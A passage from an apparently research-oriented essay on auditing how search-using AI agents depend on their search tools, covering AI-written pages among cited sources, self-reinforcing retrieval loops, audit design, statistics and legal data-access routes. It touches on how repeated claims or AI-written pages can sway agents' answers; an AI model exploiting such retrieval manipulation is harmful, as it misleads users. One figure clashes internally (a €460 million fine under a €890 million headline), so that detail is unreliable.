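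Researchers haven't settled which features matter. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes the preference to predictable wording, but Xion and Nejdl found that retrievers scored the more predictable of two matching passages higher only about half the time or less. The effect of training is well established for these open retrievers, but it may not apply to commercial search engines, which combine many signals and don't publish their training data.

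### AI-written pages among current sources

Commercial AI products already cite AI-written pages in their answers. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) examined 26,266 pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited in response to 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They could extract text from 19,154 of the pages, and the detection program Pangram classified about 16% of these as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

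ChatGPT's figure is probably too low, because it matches the number of flagged pages divided by all the pages ChatGPT cited, including those the researchers couldn't read. If they were able to read the same share of ChatGPT's pages as of the whole sample, the figure for readable pages alone would be about 10%, slightly above Perplexity's.

The overall figure may also be too low. Pangram made no errors on 200 human-written texts from before 2022, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text. If it misses the same proportion elsewhere, the true share is about 23% (16% / 0.69). That estimate assumes that AI wrote all 105 articles, which the researchers could not confirm.

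The audit doesn't show that the products prefer AI-written pages, because it has no baseline for how common such pages are on the same subjects. If they make up 30% of the relevant web, then 16% to 23% would mean that the products cite them less often than if they chose pages at random. AI-written pages also aren't necessarily wrong.

### When models read their own articles

As such pages accumulate, they could take a disproportionate share of the top search results. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated this by starting with ten Google results for each of 1,000 queries and adding up to 20 AI-written articles that recombined the contents of those results. When these articles made up half of the pool, they took 68% of the top ten places with BM25 and 76% with a language model as the ranker. At two-thirds of the pool, they took about 80% with both.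 BM25 favoured them here, unlike in the 2023 study, probably because the articles were written to include important keywords.

Answer accuracy stayed at roughly 68% to 70%, so an accuracy test would have missed the change. But an agent that found eight of these articles that agreed would have little more evidence than the original ten pages contained. When the researchers added deliberately false articles instead, the language model kept almost all of them out of the top ten, while BM25 gave them up to 24% of those positions.

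In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had a model answer a question from real web pages, turn its answer into an article, and then answer the question again with that article among its sources. They repeated this for up to 30 rounds, using 1,019 questions that had no single correct answer. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. This did not happen in control runs without the model's own articles.

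One question was about the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site. At first, the model named xQc in half of its answers. After five rounds, it named xQc in all of them and had dropped Ninja, whom it had often mentioned before. When Druck and Smith repeated the simulation, different names remained each time. A small advantage in the first few answers, whether from chance or from a search engine's ranking, could therefore become permanent.

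The model's weights never changed in these simulations, so the skew isn't a lasting disposition of the model. Changing the search tool might not remove it, because another engine could index the same articles. But the simulations made the loop much tighter than it is on the real web. Nobody published new human-written pages, and in two of the three designs the model always received its own articles. In practice, the loop requires people to publish a product's answers and the product to retrieve them for similar questions. The audit of cited sources doesn't show how often that happens, because Pangram flagged text as AI-generated without tracing it to an earlier answer.

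## What an audit of the retrieval layer requires

Most of these studies covered only part of the path from a search engine to an agent's answer. Search audits usually recorded results but no answers, most citation audits recorded answers but not what the agent had read, and the RAG experiments skipped the search step. An audit of the retrieval layer would follow the same questions from query to answer and change one thing at a time. Researchers have already built most of the parts for such an audit, but nobody has combined them to study contested questions.

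### The records

Selvam and Ghosh kept unusually full logs when they compared three search providers. For each question, they saved the exact text sent to the model, every search, the provider's raw response, the version of it that the model saw, each attempt to open a page, and the answer. An audit needs at least these records:

| Record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Every query, in order | To tell a one-sided query from a one-sided engine |
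| Every result, with its rank, address and snippet | To see what the agent could have opened but didn't |
| Pages opened, including failed attempts | To tell a page that blocked the agent from one it ignored |
| The exact text shown to the model | To find out whether the fetcher cut a page short or used an old copy |
| The answer and its citations | To compare what the agent cited with what it read |
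| Date, place, language, search settings and model version | To repeat the run and explain differences between runs |

The exact text an agent received matters because page fetchers have limits. The fetcher Selvam and Ghosh used timed out after 15 seconds and read at most two megabytes of a page, and the log recorded whether the text had been cut short. Without that record, an agent that never received the third-year figures for shop takings would look like one that had disregarded them. They also stored a hash of each page, a short code that changes whenever the text does, so a later reader can check whether two runs used the same version.

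### Crossing models with search tools

In a crossed design, every model answers every question with every search tool. Suppose these are the shares of answers that favour restricting cars:

| | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 50% |
| Model 2 | 60% | 50% |

Changing the engine moves the answers by 15 points on average, and changing the model moves them by 5. The engine matters more to model 1 (20 points) than to model 2 (10 points), and the difference of 10 points is called the interaction. An auditor who tested only model 1 would overestimate how much model 2 depends on its search engine. With more models and search tools, the result for model *m* with tool *p* is

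y<sub>mp</sub> = μ + α<sub>m</sub> + β<sub>p</sub> + γ<sub>mp</sub> + ε

where μ is the overall average, α the effect of the model, β the effect of the tool, γ the interaction and ε random variation.

The models write their own queries, so α reflects both what a model searches for and how it reads the results. To separate the two, the auditor has each model write its first queries, sends all of them to every provider within a few minutes, and saves the lists of results. Any model can then answer from any list, including one that another model's queries produced. If model 2 favours restrictions only when it reads the results of model 1's queries, the lean comes from the queries.

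This works cleanly only for the first round of searching, because later queries depend on what the agent has already read. For later rounds, the auditor has to let each agent search freely and save the results of each search.

Providers also return different amounts of text, which can look like a difference in quality. Brave gave Selvam and Ghosh's agent enough evidence for more questions than Firecrawl did, but Firecrawl did better relative to the amount of text it returned. An audit should test each provider twice, once with its normal output and once with all outputs trimmed to the same length.

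The order of the runs also matters. Selvam and Ghosh tested the three providers one after another on a single morning, so they could not fully separate the effect of the provider from the effect of the time of day. Two hours probably made little difference, but an audit that lasts weeks should run all the combinations in random order every day, because a company may replace its system partway through, as happened in Vasilyev's study.

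### Replaying a search with one change

Logs can show that an agent read a partisan page and then gave a partisan answer, but the agent might have given the same answer without the page. To test whether the page affected the answer, the auditor changes one thing in the saved search results and has the model answer again.

| Change to the saved results | What it measures |
|---|---|
| None | Random variation in the answer |
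| Swap two results | The effect of ranking |
| Remove one result | Dependence on that page, whether or not the agent cited it |
| Add a sound page that the engine lacked | The effect of a gap in coverage |
| Change the publisher's name or the date but not the text | Trust in names and recent dates |

Removing a result is the test still missing for ChatGPT's use of the Kalamazoo Beacon and for pages that agents read but don't cite.

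Auditors can easily forget the replay with no change, but they need it to tell random variation, like that in the *CITECHOICE* citations, from an effect of the search results.

An audit should replay searches in two ways. One keeps the whole search fixed and has the model rewrite only the answer, which shows how the model weighs what it has read. The other alters one page of results and lets the agent continue, which also captures any change in what it looks for next. The second method is closer to real use but harder to interpret.

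Xiao and Yu offer a good template for the second kind. Their search tool always returns the same results for the same query, and paired runs get the same number of tool calls. They count an answer that leans towards one side as choosing it, put refusals to choose in a separate category, and compare only questions for which both runs produced a usable result. When automatic checks disagree about a grade, a second model, made by a different company than the model under test, decides it.

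Claude Fable 5's safety filter blocked invented records of past tool use, so Xiao and Yu had to leave the model out of their experiment on earlier work. They could still test it on the order of results, because a working search tool supplied the altered page in that experiment. Outsiders can't alter what the search tool returns in a finished product such as the ChatGPT app, because the company controls the tool. They can only build a similar agent from the same model, and that agent may behave differently from the app.

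### Stored results and live searches

Auditors have to save search results when they collect them, because they can't recover them later. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an agent that forecasts past events and must not see anything published after a cut-off date. Brave's date filter was fairly reliable, but the agent still needed a second check on page content. The paper also reports brief trials of five other search services, which had unreliable or missing date filters, returned only snippets, or cost too much. Even a perfect date filter would not restore the old ranking, because the engine would rank the older pages with its current method.

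Stored results drift away from what users get, and they leave out the effects of the user's location, the app's instructions and any experiments the company is running. The bots in Damião and colleagues' election audit came closer to ordinary use, but nobody could rerun their searches with one result removed.

A practical audit would use stored search results for most of its questions and ask the live product a smaller sample every month. If the live product favoured car bans in 65% of its answers, but in 50% when tested with stored results, those results would no longer be a good guide to the product, and the auditor would need to collect new ones.

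### Questions and baselines chosen in advance

Selvam and Ghosh drew their 100 questions from an existing set of 254. They grouped the set by topic, by how fast the answers change, and by whether search results tend to conflict or be unhelpful. They then sampled each group in proportion to its size, using a published random seed so that others could check the draw. The method is sound, but only nine of the questions were about politics, and all of them had a correct answer. An audit of values needs questions on which informed people differ, from many subjects and in several languages. It should include local questions, where indexes differ most, and use both a neutral and a loaded wording of each question.

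If the auditor publishes every question, developers can tune their agents to those questions. Keeping half the questions secret until after the run would reduce this problem, and the auditor could publish a hash of the secret half beforehand to prove that nobody changed it later.

The auditor also has to name a baseline before seeing any results. In Damião and colleagues' audit, using media coverage instead of polls as the baseline almost halved the radical right's excess on Google, so an auditor who chose the baseline afterwards could pick the one that gave the result they preferred. An auditor can report several baselines if they have said in advance which one will decide the main result.

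The law provides a baseline in one narrow area. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the largest platforms may not rank their own services more favourably than other companies'. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for doing so in search, according to its announcement, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search* (Saran, 2026) reports that British law now requires Google to rank ordinary results objectively. This standard is much broader and harder to test, because someone has to decide what an objective ranking of pages about car bans would look like.

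An auditor can swap one search tool for another without choosing a baseline, because the swap measures only how much the agent depends on its search tool. It does not show which tool is skewed.

### How many questions an audit needs

To compare the share of answers that favour one side under two conditions, the number of independent answers needed for each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

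Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true shares. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For shares of 45% and 55%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390. An audit therefore needs about 400 answers per condition to detect a difference of 10 points around 50%, and about 1,600 to detect a difference of 5 points, because halving the difference quadruples the number.

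Asking the same question many times is a poor way to reach these numbers. If an auditor collects *m* answers to each of *k* questions, and answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

k·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent answers. With 40 questions, ten answers to each and a correlation of 0.6, the 400 answers are worth only about 63.

Putting the same questions to both conditions helps a great deal, because the auditor can then compare the answers question by question. The number of questions needed becomes

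n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (d − δ²) / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect and *d* is the share of questions on which the two answers disagree. If the verdict changes on 20% of questions, detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 150 questions. If the two answers were unrelated, *d* would be about 50% and the number would return to 390. Some of the disagreement is random, so repeating each question a few times and averaging the answers can lower the number further.

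In Selvam and Ghosh's data, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy between Brave and Tavily was about nine points on 100 questions, which implies that only one provider's answer was right on roughly 21 of them. With that much disagreement, a 100-question audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 13 points or more.

In a crossed design, an auditor needs about 780 answers in each of the four cells to detect an interaction of 10 points, assuming independent answers and shares near 50%. That is twice the 390 needed per group for a simple difference. More comparisons also increase the chance of a false alarm. Three search tools make three pairs to compare, and a standard correction for this raises the 390 to about 520.

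Computing costs are unlikely to be the obstacle. Selvam and Ghosh's agent used between 54,000 and 60,000 tokens (word fragments) per question. Testing four models with three search tools on 400 questions would take 4,800 runs, or roughly 270 million tokens. At an example price of $3 per million tokens, that would cost about $800. Writing several hundred good questions and having people grade the answers would probably cost far more.

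### From a quality test to an alignment test

An audit can test an agent's quality by scoring its accuracy and the reliability of its sources. To test alignment, meaning whether the agent's judgments are the ones its developer and users have reason to want, the audit must also measure the agent's verdicts, emphasis and trust. It also needs a standard for how much these may depend on the search tool.

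Graders can score verdicts on a scale from strongly against to strongly in favour. To measure emphasis, they can record which consideration comes first and how much of the answer each one takes up. The agent's trust in a source shows most clearly when two sources conflict and the agent sides with one. The graders should not know which search tool or model produced an answer.

Language models can do most of this grading if people check a sample. In Selvam and Ghosh's study, one of the two researchers checked 180 labels that a model had assigned and agreed with 94% of those clear enough to judge. But most of those labels concerned whether a page supported or contradicted a known answer. Emphasis is harder to judge, so an audit should have at least two people grade the same sample and publish how often they agreed.

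Whether a change in the agent's answer is a fault depends on what changed in the search results. Swapping two results, adding a second copy of a page or altering its date gives the agent almost no new evidence, so its verdict should hardly change. If the auditor removes the only study that followed shops for three years, or adds a notice that its authors have withdrawn it, the agent should become less certain or change its verdict. A good standard would set a maximum for how much the verdict may change in the first case and a minimum for the second, because without the minimum an agent that ignored everything it read would pass.

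Changing the search engine falls between the two, since a different engine may find better evidence. Experts could rate both sets of results without knowing which engine produced them. A 20-point difference in the agent's verdicts is a much stronger sign of a problem if the experts judge the two sets equally good.

Showing that dependence is small also takes more data than showing that it is large. Failing to detect a difference isn't enough, as Selvam and Ghosh point out about their own near-identical scores. To show that the difference is under 5 points, the whole confidence interval has to lie within 5 points of zero. If the true difference is zero, an audit needs about 1,700 independent answers per condition for an 80% chance of meeting that standard. If it asks the same questions in both conditions and the answers disagree on 20% of them, it needs about 690 questions.

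Any such limit is a value judgment. A limit of 5 points may be too loose for an agent that advises voters and needlessly strict for one that recommends restaurants. It would probably work best for developers to publish their own limits and for auditors to test whether the agents meet them, because critics could then challenge a weak limit directly.

### What auditors can get at now

As of December 2026, an independent researcher can run much of this design by buying access to models and to search services such as Brave. Sharing the data is harder. Selvam and Ghosh published their code, settings and summary results but withheld the search results and page text, citing the providers' policies and site owners' rights. Anyone who wants to check their labels has to repeat the searches, which will return different pages.

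Opening Google's index would help auditors most, because they could then separate coverage bias from ranking bias. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) orders Google to give qualified competitors a list of every document in its web index, including each document's address, its spam score, and the times Google first saw and last crawled it. With that list, an auditor could check whether the three evaluations of failed car bans are missing from the index or only rank low.

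Auditors aren't competitors, though, and the licence allows recipients to use the data only to serve users through a search engine, search advertising or an AI product. Recipients may not share or sell it without permission from the court or from the technical committee that helps to enforce the judgment. Such permission appears to be the only opening for research. Google must also supply live search results to competitors, but only for queries from human users in the United States. The judgment excludes synthetic queries, which would rule out an auditor's scripted ones, and lets Google keep its usual restrictions on scraping.

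Even this access is uncertain. Both sides have appealed, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they asked for a hearing as early as 9 December. Google also says enforcers are demanding more than the court ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

The EU has a similar scheme with similar limits. A binding decision under the DMA requires Google to share search data from January 2027, and AI chatbots with search functions are eligible to receive it, as the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains. The data include queries, the results people saw, their positions and clicks. But recipients must run a search service with at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, which rules out a university, and may not pass the data to anyone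 else, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* that Google has appealed this decision too.

The better route for researchers is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates large online platforms and search engines in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT was the only AI assistant in the announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, which gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations.

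*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the access to data that the designation will give researchers. Under Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks, including harm to elections and media diversity. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Article 40(12) gives other researchers, including those at non-profits, a right to data publicly accessible on the service's interface.

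The difference between these two rights matters a lot for an audit of the retrieval layer. Article 40(12) probably won't give researchers access to the pages ChatGPT retrieved but didn't cite, because the interface shows answers and links. A vetted researcher could ask for those pages, along with the queries and rankings, but nobody has yet tested how much OpenAI must hand over. It is also unclear how far the designation covers answers ChatGPT gives without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If it doesn't, researchers could have trouble getting the no-search answers they need for comparison.

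Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but the Act gives researchers no such powers of their own. The Commission's powers concern the model, so they may not extend to the search index behind it.

### The case for secrecy and how to meet it

Search companies have reasonable grounds for keeping some of this secret. Site owners who knew exactly how a search engine ranks pages would write pages to exploit it, and users would get worse results. An audit doesn't need the ranking formula, however, because it works from queries, results and answers. Publishing the findings is a harder problem, because manipulators could use them. If an audit showed that repeating a claim sways a particular agent, for example, a lobby group would know to repeat its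 own claims. Like security researchers, auditors could tell the company first and publish the details after it has had time to fix the fault.

Google's main objection is privacy. Google (2025) told the American court that letting competitors sell or share its data would violate users' privacy and security, and it says the European decision doesn't anonymise people's searches sufficiently. The risk is real, since people type their names, illnesses and addresses into search engines, but most of the audit uses the auditor's own questions and needs no data about users.

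User data would help mainly in choosing realistic questions, and the European decision offers a model for preparing the data. Google must remove account names, internet addresses and exact times, and drop queries that contain rare terms or are unusually long. It must also place each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Recipients must pass an independent audit before they get the data and at least once a year afterwards.

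Anonymising data can also remove what an auditor most needs. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Google's earlier scheme kept a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. The Commission found that this removed 90% to 100% of unique queries. The new method keeps many more, but it still drops long ones, and people often write long questions to AI agents. Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, also warned that the proposed method might not be sufficient in other circumstances. For agents, donated chat histories like those Amani and colleagues collected may be a better source of questions, because the donors have agreed to share them.

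Trade secrets are the weakest of the three objections, at least for the records this audit needs. Neither the American judgment nor the European decision requires Google to share its algorithms, and the American judgment also exempts ranking signals. The US Department of Justice argued that Google had exaggerated its intellectual property claims and that rivals could receive index data without being able to reverse-engineer its search engine. The court then ordered Google to give part of that data to competitors. A university that has no search engine and accepts the same security conditions seems unlikely to be a greater commercial threat.

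Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. The US District Court for the District of Columbia required competitors to requalify each year to guard against misuse, and its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that an audit after the fact may come too late to prevent harm. One way to reduce this risk is to keep the data with the company. An auditor could submit 1,000 web addresses and learn only which ones are in the index and when the crawler last visited them. That would be enough to test for many coverage gaps but of little use to a competitor. For replays, the company could run the auditor's code on its own machines and return only the answers and scores.

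Data that a company supplies about itself also need checking. *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026) reports a complaint by DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, that recipients under the European scheme face external audits but nobody outside Google checks the cost and filtering figures that Google reports. Before receiving an agent's logs, an auditor could have volunteers ask the agent several hundred questions from ordinary accounts and record the answers. If those conversations were missing from the logs, or the logged answers differed from the ones the volunteers saw, the auditor would know not to rely on the rest of the logs.
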